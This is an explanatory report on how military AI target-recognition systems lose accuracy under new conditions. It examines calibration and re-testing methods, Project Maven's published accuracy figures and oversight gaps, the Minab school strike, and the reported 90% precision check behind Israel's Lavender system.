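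Simpson blamed the training data, and Shaya's results suggest that it needed images taken close to the new angle. With the total number of images fixed, adding more angles didn't help. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, but one trained on the same number of images split between 15° and 30° scored 63.9%. Images close to the new angle are hard to get for military targets, as Defense One points out, and developers increasingly use artificial ones.

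In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated radar images of ten military vehicles. The team came from a US Navy research centre, the Air Force Research Laboratory's munitions directorate and a contractor. Networks trained on clean simulations scored between 11% and 26% on real images. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised the scores to between 73% and 92%. These higher scores are somewhat inflated, because the team chose the noise level based on results from those same real images.

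### Correcting the scores with newly verified cases

Temperature scaling divides every $z_k$ by a number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of cases with known answers. In the launcher example, $T = 2$ lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so the labels and the accuracy don't change.

The cases must come from the conditions in which the force will use the model. Dong and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of the networks.

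| Correction | Known answers for the new images? | LeNet-5 | DenseNet-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 61.9% | 80.8% |
| Temperature scaling on the old images | No | 61.3% | 77.2% |
| Dong and colleagues' method | No | 21.5% | 38.4% |
| Calibration with answers for the new images | Yes | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Temperature scaling on old data barely helped. The result in the last row comes from a different calibration technique, so it shows how much new answers can help, but not how well temperature scaling would work with them. Recognising digits is very different from recognising missiles, though the uncorrected errors are about as large as the one Simpson's figures imply.

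Temperature scaling also has a limit that matters for a gap of this size. If a model chooses only between "missile" and "no missile", no value of $T$ can bring a score of 0.9 below 0.5, let alone down to 0.25. A more flexible correction appears in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), which applies it to a network that judges whether an image contains a vehicle. It converts the score $x$ into a corrected score $p$ with two adjustable numbers, a shift $\delta$ and a scale $\gamma$:

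$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \delta\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 1/27$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.25. Engineers again need known outcomes to find these values.

After correction, the model's confidence would reflect its error rate, but it would still be wrong three times in four. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses an experiment on street scenes in which recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the fog still made it worse at locating objects. In another experiment, a detector tested on an unfamiliar set of driving images erred mostly by missing objects, which recalibration can't fix because a missed object has no score to correct.

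A correction also goes out of date. If the verified cases come from open farmland in summer, the force assumes that the same $T$ will suit a town in winter, or vehicles that the enemy has since covered with nets.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

Another approach is to detect images unlike the training data and send them to a person. The simplest version flags any image whose top score is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that this assumes unknown objects will receive low scores. If Simpson's model gave its wrong labels scores of around 0.9, this method would not have flagged those images.

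Rainey and colleagues tested a version that uses the list of numbers the network's last hidden layer produces for each image. The software measures how far each training image's list is from its nearest neighbour and sets a threshold that only 1% of the training images exceed. It then flags any new image whose distance is above that threshold. The team trained 50 networks and examined four closely.

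| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean simulated images | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real images from familiar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real images from about 30° above the horizontal | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The networks did best on the clean simulations, but the software flagged many more of those than of the real images from familiar angles. On the images from the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was the most accurate. Across all 50 networks, the share of unflagged images at that angle had almost no correlation with accuracy. The steeper-angle test used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the individual percentages are uncertain.

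On real images from familiar angles, all four networks were less accurate when an image was flagged. One network got 52% of the flagged images right, compared with 76% of the rest. An analyst could use the flags to decide which images to check first, but a commander couldn't use them to estimate the model's accuracy. Deception also defeats the method by making a target look familiar. A launcher under the cover of an ordinary lorry would probably not be flagged.

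### Giving a set of labels instead of one

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels. Shafer and Vovk (2007) state in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* that, for a chosen error rate $\epsilon$, this set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability $1 - \epsilon$.

Engineers usually run the finished model on, say, 99 verified images and record how far the true label's score falls below 1 for each image. For an error rate of 10%, they take the 90th smallest shortfall as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new image includes every label with a score of at least 0.3. The set for an unclear image may contain both "launcher" and "lorry", which is a cue for the analyst to look again.

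*Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds for any trained classifier, but only if the verified images and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. A new sensor at a new angle breaks that condition. If the wrong labels in Simpson's test had softmax scores of 0.9, no other label could have scored above 0.1, and the prediction set for each of those images would have held only the wrong label. Overall, the sets would have contained the correct label about 25% of the time instead of the guaranteed 90%.

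Shafer and Vovk designed the method for a setting in which the true label becomes known before the next prediction, but a drone unit may not learn what it saw for weeks, if ever.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the answers

When engineers have no verified cases, they can try to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The crudest estimate is the average confidence score, which is correct if the scores are calibrated. In Simpson's test, that average would presumably have been 90%.

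*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) proposes a more careful method. It first adapts a model to unlabelled images from the new conditions, then estimates the adapted model's accuracy there and adjusts the confidence scores to match. According to the paper, earlier methods for this task "don't work at all", which is at least a reason to be wary of products advertised as doing it.

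Any such estimate has to rely on a pattern that held somewhere else. *Transfer Learning with Pretrained Remote Sensing Transformers* (2022) describes a way to look for one. The researchers trained land-cover models on one biome, ran them on another and calculated how closely confidence tracked accuracy, which required labels for both biomes. An army could run the same study on terrain where it has already fought, but it would have to assume that the same pattern holds on the next front.

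Dong and colleagues' method, which also needs no new answers, cut the error on LeNet-5 by about two-thirds. It assumes that an image with a given appearance is as likely to show a launcher in the new place as in the old one, which is false if an enemy disguises its launchers. Some other methods retrain a model on its own high-confidence labels. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* warns that this can amplify errors when the model's confidence scores are unreliable. With a model like Simpson's, about three-quarters of those labels might be wrong.

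A handful of verified cases would have been far more informative. A model that is right 90% of the time would get four or fewer of ten independent cases right in only about one in 7,000 tests, while a model that is right 25% of the time would do so in 92% of tests. Testing the model on ten missiles in known positions, viewed by the new sensor from the new angle, would almost certainly have exposed a gap as large as the one Simpson described. Detecting smaller drops in accuracy takes much larger samples, and in a war even ten enemy missiles in known positions may be hard to find.

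## Project Maven: nine years of use and few published accuracy figures

Project Maven is the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding people and objects in military images with machine learning. It began in April 2017 with drone video, and by 2026 its software had more than 100,000 users and was helping American forces choose targets in a war with Iran. Unlike the experimental model in Simpson's test, Maven's models have been in the field for years. If American forces routinely revalidate target recognition, there should be evidence of it from Maven. Only a handful of accuracy figures are public, and none comes with a published test report.

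### Three kinds of software under one name

Journalists and officials use the name "Maven" for vision models, the platform that displays their output, and language models that now run inside it. A vision model's accuracy does not show how often a language model is wrong, so it matters which of the three a figure or an accusation refers to.

The vision models came first. They detect, tag and track objects or people in images from aircraft and satellites, according to the *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) from the Office of Inspector General at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses such images for the armed forces. Google was an early partner but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, names Microsoft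 and Amazon Web Services among the companies that make the models. Another supplier, Clarifai, had earlier used its software to recognise wedding cakes.

The platform is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. Manson calls it "Google Earth for war", a map with white dots that carry information such as an object's coordinates and whether it is friendly. It also matches targets with nearby aircraft and weapons. *Building the Tech Coalition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform with technology companies in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The introduction to Manson's interview describes Palantir as taking over the project from Google, without clearly distinguishing the map from the models that feed it.

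Language models process text, such as intelligence reports. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Palantir's platform included Anthropic's language model Claude, and earlier reports said it had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A language model is more likely to misread a report or repeat an outdated one than to label a tree as a person, as a vision model may, so testers would need a different kind of test to find out how often it errs. No accuracy figure for the language models' work on targeting appears to be public.

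### Early errors and the war in Ukraine

The team sent its first model to the Middle East in December 2017, after six months of development. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says the model searched video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Results elsewhere were erratic. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and that a year later other models in Afghanistan mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

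Some objects in drone video are only three pixels across. The Pentagon had hoped to distinguish men, women and children, which practised analysts could often do by eye, but Manson says that Microsoft at one point gave up on finer categories and built a model with two classes, people and vehicles. A two-class model will usually score higher than a ten-class model on the same video because it has fewer ways to be wrong, but it is less useful for deciding whom a force may lawfully attack. Accuracy may therefore rise between two versions of a model only because the developers made the task easier.

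Manson writes that the models improved considerably after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when American staff used them to find Russian equipment and passed its location to Ukrainian forces as "points of interest". On one day that year, Maven found more than 260 potential targets. The models had trouble with snow, and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

More than 1,500 models were candidates in 2021–22, and about two dozen went into use for Ukraine. Someone presumably compared them on test images, though the scores aren't public. Choosing the best of so many also inflates the winners' scores. Suppose, in an invented case, that all 1,500 were right 60% of the time, and that each took a test of 100 images with errors independent of the others'. The standard error of each score would be

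$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 4.9 \text{ points},$$

and the 24 highest scores would average about 72% by luck alone. The real candidates surely differed in quality, so the inflation would have been smaller. But only a second test on fresh images could have shown how good the chosen models were, even before anything changed at the front.

### The published figures

The most useful comparison is from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven did worse in snow. The table lists these results with the other public figures.

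| Date | Conditions | Figure | Test or use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | ScanEagle video, a week into combat trials | About 80% for people, vehicles and types of building | Trial during operations | Trajectory Magazine, citing Defense One |
| Reported in 2024 | Comparison with Army analysts | About 60%; analysts 84% | Test | Bloomberg |
| Not given | Afghanistan | 70% success rate | Unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
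| Not given | Philippines, people in front of jungle | 30% success rate | Unclear | *Point, click, destroy* |
| "Long after" deployment in Ukraine | Ground searched by Maven | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | Apparently use | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Not given | One video in which a shepherd walks into view | Found in under a second; an analyst took 40 seconds | Test on the same video | *Point, click, destroy* |

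The percentages can't be compared directly, so they don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024. The sensors, the object classes and the difficulty of the images may all have changed. None of the accounts gives the number of images, and "accuracy" could mean the share of real targets found or the share of labels that were right. If the 60% is the share of real targets found, Maven missed two in five. It could still be useful, because software can search far more images than any staff of analysts.

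The drop from Afghanistan to the Philippines is the clearest public evidence of distribution shift in Maven itself. When the terrain changed from dusty yellow ground to green jungle, the success rate fell by more than half, much as it did for radar models on new terrain in *ATRNet-STAR*. Someone must have checked the output against ground truth in the Philippines at least once to arrive at the 30%, but the review doesn't mention who did it, whether the model was already in use there, or whether anyone restricted it afterwards.

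The figure from Ukraine matters most to a person looking at the map. If a model finds 60% of targets and makes ten incorrect detections per square kilometre, then over 100 square kilometres with one target each, it produces 60 correct detections and 1,000 wrong ones, so about 6% are right. With ten targets per square kilometre, 600 of 1,600 detections are right, or about 38%. It's unclear whether the published figure counts every raw detection or only those that passed a confidence threshold, and analysts may have removed many detections before they reached anyone who could order an attack.

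An American force was about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd. Staff later ran Maven on the video, and it found him quickly. That speed could save lives, but one success on a clip chosen because it contained a man isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

Nearly all these figures reached the public through journalists, several of them through Manson. Lawfare's favourable review of her book notes that readers might wonder whether officials sometimes gave her a curated view. Nobody appears to have published calibration figures, so it isn't possible to tell whether Maven's confidence scores remained reliable in the jungle or the snow.

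### What is known about re-testing

NGA has had the means to test the models for several years. In April 2022 its then director, Robert Sharp, said the agency was taking over Maven's labelled data, algorithms and test capabilities (MeriTalk, 2022). NGA took over the work on images that December, and the Pentagon's central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, took the rest. NGA hasn't published the results of its tests, how often it repeats them, or what accuracy a model must keep to stay in use.

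In 2024, the agency started a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence). According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of a programme's development and test procedures. An accreditor can find that a developer tested on too few images or reused its training images in the test, but accreditation needn't include a new count of the model's errors.

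Frank Whitworth, Sharp's successor, presented the scheme as a way to keep everyone who works on the agency's AI code "principled". NGA announced it alongside a $700 million data-labelling competition, which Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024) describes. NGA could use some of the labelled images for revalidation if it kept them out of training, but whether it does so isn't public.

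By May 2026, the agency was inviting companies to have their vision models accredited in a 90-day process. isstracker.pl's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a repost of a SpaceNews report, says that an accredited model counts as vetted for operational use, which could help its maker win contracts. This is in effect initial testing, and no published rule appears to make the accreditation expire or to require a new one when the developer retrains the model or a unit takes it to another theatre.

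The closest thing to an outside check is a joint evaluation by the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA. Its objective, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its work and fielded it, which is different from measuring how often the models are right. In their report, issued on 10 February 2026, the inspectors found significant progress and wide use among analysts and military commands.

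The inspectors also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities and its sustainment, although they noted that this was outside the scope of their work. Sustainment is the military term for keeping a system working after fielding, and for a classifier it ought to include ongoing validation. Staff can run good tests without a formal process, so NGA may still have re-tested its models, but the lack of one makes tests easier for a busy team to skip. The inspectors' one recommendation, a documented process with milestones and a sustainment plan, is listed as open. The full report, Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven*, is classified.

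Updating is better documented than validation. At a conference in September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that his office develops algorithms and distributes them, and that the units using them then rework the process "to improve things" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He gave no figures for the improvement.

Analysts' corrections are a poor substitute for ground truth, even though they are an obvious source of data for retraining. The Army analysts in Bloomberg's comparison were right 84% of the time, so a model that always agreed with them would misidentify about one object in six, yet it would score 100% on a test that used their labels as the answers. The corrections also leave out most of the targets the model missed, as does any check that starts from alarms.

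There are also practical obstacles. When the Maven team wanted to build a model for hunting submarines, it found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission, and the Navy resisted for a while before handing over data. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told the conference that the department is short of secure computing power because it can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. Training needs much more computing than testing does, so the shortage explains slow updates better than it explains a lack of tests.

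### Permanent status and the move to the Pentagon's AI office

In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record" by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget, which gives it steadier funding. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced that the change took effect. On 22 September, Harper still described the change only as an instruction.

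Maven's new status as a program of record may not require re-testing. NGA's part of Maven had held that status since November 2023, and the inspectors' report that it lacked a sustainment process came out more than two years later.

Oversight of Maven also moved from NGA to the Pentagon's AI office in 2026, though NGA was still running its accreditation campaign in May. It is unclear which office now tests models already in use, whether NGA's testers and their records moved too, and whether the AI office accepts NGA's accreditations or will replace them. The inspectors had addressed their recommendation to NGA, which may no longer control the whole programme.

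### Targeting in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, American forces had used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system existed. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

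Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the platform has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Staff therefore have fewer separate programs whose results might contradict Maven's.

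Officials and Palantir have described the results in terms of speed. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning strikes on about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He claimed that in Iran one person did the work for twice as many in two weeks. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", as quoted in NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Neither man gave an error rate. If planners had misidentified 1% of the 13,000 targets, 130 strikes would have been mistaken.

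It may be impossible to work out Maven's real accuracy from the military's records. Reporters for The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, asked about AI's part in an earlier deadly strike. A spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026). The platform may keep logs that the spokesperson didn't know about or didn't want to discuss. But if the answer was correct, even a perfect investigation of every strike would not produce an accuracy figure for Maven, because nobody could tell which targets it had helped to choose.

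### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least two strikes hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, during lessons. The news outlet Drop Site counted at least 156 dead, 120 of them children, as reported in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

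The school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, and in December 2025 dozens of people were apparently playing in the courtyard. These details come from *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore (2026).

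Two anonymous sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told CNN that American forces had hit the school by accident. They said Central Command had prepared the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had contributed to the mistake.

Later reports from unnamed sources gave more detail. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a July CNN report that much of the intelligence on the war's opening targets was over ten years old. Analysts had updated records of mobile and more dangerous targets before those of fixed sites. The databases flagged old records for review, but senior commanders approved some targets with flagged records anyway. Two sources attributed this to "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that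 hit Iranian school*. An analyst had noticed the change at the site, but the note was in a separate tool and never reached the database used for the strike list.

If these reports are right, the military already had a system that marked old information in its target records as due for review, roughly like an expiry date, but commanders in a hurry could go ahead without the review.

AI's part in the strike is disputed. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the strike to human error. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports an analysis in which a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. In October, however, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg report that investigators in the internal inquiry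 had found that over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

These accounts may be compatible, since trusting software too much is also a human error. But "over-reliance" could refer to the platform, a language model or something else, and nothing public shows that a vision model labelled the school as a military building. If the target came from an old database record, a vision model may never have examined the site. In that case, re-testing Maven's models for accuracy would not have prevented the strike, though comparing recent satellite images with old ones might have. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

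More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether AI, including the Maven Smart System, had identified the school as a target, Military Times reported, and 46 Senate Democrats sent a similar request. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a television interview that the strike was under investigation and that "we never target civilians". His office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). When the BBC asked Palantir's Louis Mosley about responsibility for such decisions, he answered "That's not our role" and left it with the military, Dataconomy reported.

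The full investigation began in March. On 13 July, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded its findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it back until after the November elections, while the Pentagon officially maintained that the investigation was still going on.

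A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days can't start while the Pentagon considers the inquiry unfinished. The Pentagon had still not named a cause on 22 November, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) relayed a report from The Atlantic.

Central Command also had fewer people to investigate such cases. The Pentagon had built up a staff of around 200 to help prevent civilian harm and assess it after attacks. Such assessments are one of the few ways a force learns that it misidentified a target. Former members of that staff told ProPublica that the administration had eliminated about 90% of the mission. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, although officials later refilled a few posts.

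## Lavender: an accuracy estimate said to rest on one early sample

Project Maven's public accuracy figures come without sample sizes. More has been reported about how the Israeli military allegedly tested Lavender, a system that unnamed Israeli intelligence officers say picked out suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender classifies people from surveillance data, such as their patterns of communication, rather than objects in images. The officers say the army approved Lavender for mass use after checking a few hundred cases. The military denies having a system of this kind.

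The allegations come from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published jointly with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. He interviewed six officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds some details, but it relies on the same six interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation.

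### What the officers described

By their account, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system looked for similar characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. People above a chosen threshold became potential targets. Four of the officers said the list reached 37,000 names at one stage.

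+972 Magazine also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by "Colonel Yoav", who headed the data-science and AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the American National Security Agency. He described software that ranked people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said that his side set the threshold and that people made the final decisions.

The officers said Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked, and found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists. Officers no longer had to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

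A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man. The army assumed that a woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check couldn't show whether a man was a civilian. B. said the most common error involved a militant who had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

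Another officer said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about an individual, because "you know that statistically it's fine". If that is accurate, the 90% figure had replaced most of the review of individual cases, and officers relied on it more than Patriot crews relied on the symbols on their screens.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed this account in a statement that The Guardian printed in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The IDF called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It denied having any AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one.

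The IDF says Lavender is "simply a database" that cross-references intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It says analysts use information systems as tools, and that its directives require them to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions. The military said it also assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and thoroughly examines exceptional incidents. UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April 2024 IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information before operations.

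Some of the disagreement may be between rules and practice, since directives can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. But the accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. Colonel Yoav's lecture supports the officers on that point, at least by showing evidence that Unit 8200 had built such software before the war. The lecture doesn't corroborate the sample or the 90% figure, and the IDF's statement doesn't address either.

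Even if the IDF's description is correct, the records could still need regular checks. A database that links a phone to a militant becomes wrong when he gives the phone away, much as the American target records for Minab reportedly became wrong when a school separated from a military base.

### What a sample of 300 can establish

Having people check a random sample is a sound way to estimate an error rate, and in this respect the reported procedure is better than anything public about Maven. The staff sampled people whom Lavender had marked, so the 90% figure estimates precision. It does not measure how many militants the system missed.

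The officers said only "several hundred", so suppose that the staff checked 300 people and found 270 correctly marked. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat{p} = 0.9$ is the share found correct, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$. It runs from about 86% to 93%. With 200 cases it would run from 85% to 93%, and with 500 from 87% to 92%, so the exact sample size matters little.

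If the interval applied to all 37,000 names, between about 2,600 and 5,200 people would have been on the list by mistake. But the interval accounts only for chance in which names were sampled. It assumes that the checkers were right, and it applies only to the software version, threshold and definition of a militant in use when they drew the sample.

The checkers may have had little independent evidence. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and didn't know who they were. If the staff relied on the same phone records as Lavender, they could easily have repeated its mistakes. For example, if they confirmed every real militant but also accepted half of the people Lavender had marked wrongly, they would have reported 90% precision for a system whose true precision was 80%, and a larger sample wouldn't have corrected the overestimate.

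It is also unclear what counted as a correct answer. +972 Magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the remaining 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so its affiliates could include police officers and civil servants. Suppose a sample of 300 people contained 210 fighters, 60 police or civil-defence workers, and 30 people with no connection to Hamas. Precision would be 90% if the checkers counted any affiliate as correct, but 70% if they counted only fighters.

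### When the threshold or the definition changes

B. said commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough "we attacked at a lower threshold". A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so precision will usually fall. The original sample can't show how far it fell, because it contained nobody below the old threshold.

The table gives an invented example in which the sample was accurate for the first 20,000 people marked.

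| | Above the original threshold | Added by lowering it | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People marked | 20,000 | 17,000 | 37,000 |
| Militants among them | 18,000 | 8,500 | 26,500 |
| Precision | 90% | 50% | 72% |

Even the 72% for the whole list would mislead an officer on the day of the change. B. said the army got through its existing targets very quickly. If so, the next people it attacked would come mostly from the middle column, where the system was right half the time.

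Raising the threshold is safer than lowering it. If the staff had recorded the rating of each person they checked, they could have recalculated precision for a higher threshold using only the people rated above it, although from fewer cases. Estimating precision for a lower threshold without checking more people would require calibrated ratings. In their published accounts, the officers don't mention anyone comparing the ratings with the results of the checks.

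B. said the definition of a militant also changed, and that when it was broader, the system produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. He thought this made the system more likely to select civilians with similar communication patterns. If the people scoring a test use the same broad definition, they will count many of those selections as correct.

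There is some reason to doubt that Lavender's precision was still 90% when its list was longest. At that precision, 33,300 of the 37,000 people listed would have been militants. The Guardian reports that pre-war American and Israeli estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people. Those estimates exclude Islamic Jihad, whose members could make up the difference, and the estimates may also have been low. But Lavender would still have had to find a very large share of the militants in Gaza while making few mistakes. It seems more likely that precision had fallen or that "militant" had come to include more people.

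### The population changed as well

The war could have made the accuracy estimate out of date even if the army had not changed the threshold. One officer said that in war Palestinians change phones all the time, lose them, or give them to friends and relatives. Most of the population also had to leave home.

A book that the commander of Unit 8200 wrote under a pen name gives examples of characteristics that could raise a person's rating in a system like Lavender, including changing phones every few months and moving house frequently. The book doesn't mention Lavender itself, and the characteristics that Lavender used aren't public. If they included these two, the war would have made large numbers of civilians look more like militants.

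Militants were so rare that a small change of this kind would matter. If 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong, Lavender had wrongly marked about 0.16% of the roughly 2.27 million people who weren't militants. Doubling that rate to 0.33% would add another 3,700 mistakes and lower precision from 90% to 82%.

Engineers may have changed the software too. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and adjusted its search parameters during the first few weeks of the war. The sample dates from about two weeks in, so it is unclear whether officers went on to use the version that the staff checked.

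A new sample could have been small. Suppose staff had checked 100 of the people added by a lower threshold and found 50 correctly marked. The 95% confidence interval would have run from 40% to 60%, easily enough to show that the old figure didn't apply. The army had reportedly made several hundred such checks in the first two weeks of the war. A repeat would, however, have had the same difficulty establishing ground truth.

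The 20-second check could also have given a rough warning that accuracy was falling. The army assumed that women on the list were mistakes. If so, the share of women was a minimum error rate, and a rise in it would have been a reason to take a new sample. The published accounts don't say whether anyone counted them.

### Questions that better accuracy would not settle

Most of the dispute about Lavender concerns the strikes. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and the officers said the army preferred to bomb such men at home. The IDF says it makes no such assessments by category and doesn't attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal commentary, cites a description of Lavender as a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine" and notes that the IDF rejected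 "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

Re-testing can't resolve that dispute or replace a legal review of the weapon. Even a perfectly accurate list of militants would not settle whether the army may kill a low-ranking one at home with his family. But even someone who considers all the strikes on real militants lawful has reason to want the error rate measured again.

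The 90% figure also covered only one step in choosing a strike. Separate software, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person entered his home. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house before the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Another program estimated how many civilians were inside. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood thought to have left, so a house of ten people in a half-empty neighbourhood counted as five. The officers said that, to save time, the army didn't watch houses to check these estimates, and one recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

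### What is known about later checks

B. said that officers at first checked the machine's output for errors, but "at some point we relied on the automatic system". None of the published testimony describes a second sample after the threshold or the definition changed, but Unit 8200 could have re-tested its software without telling the officers who used the lists.

If the officers are right, the strikes provided little new ground truth. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence had checked after attacks on individuals whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to phone calls between bereaved relatives. According to +972 Magazine, the army dropped this procedure for junior militants marked by AI, to save time. The air force reported whether the building had been destroyed, but officers didn't know whether the target had been inside. The army kept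 the procedure for senior commanders, whose identities it had verified more carefully.

The officers disagree about how long the mass use of Lavender lasted. "E." said the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another officer said that a few weeks later, as Israeli brigades entered Gaza, the tracking software came to include everyone Lavender had marked. If E. is right, much of the bombing came before the sample that supposedly justified it. On the other officer's account, the army was still relying on the 90% accuracy estimate after the fighting had changed the population from which the sample was drawn.

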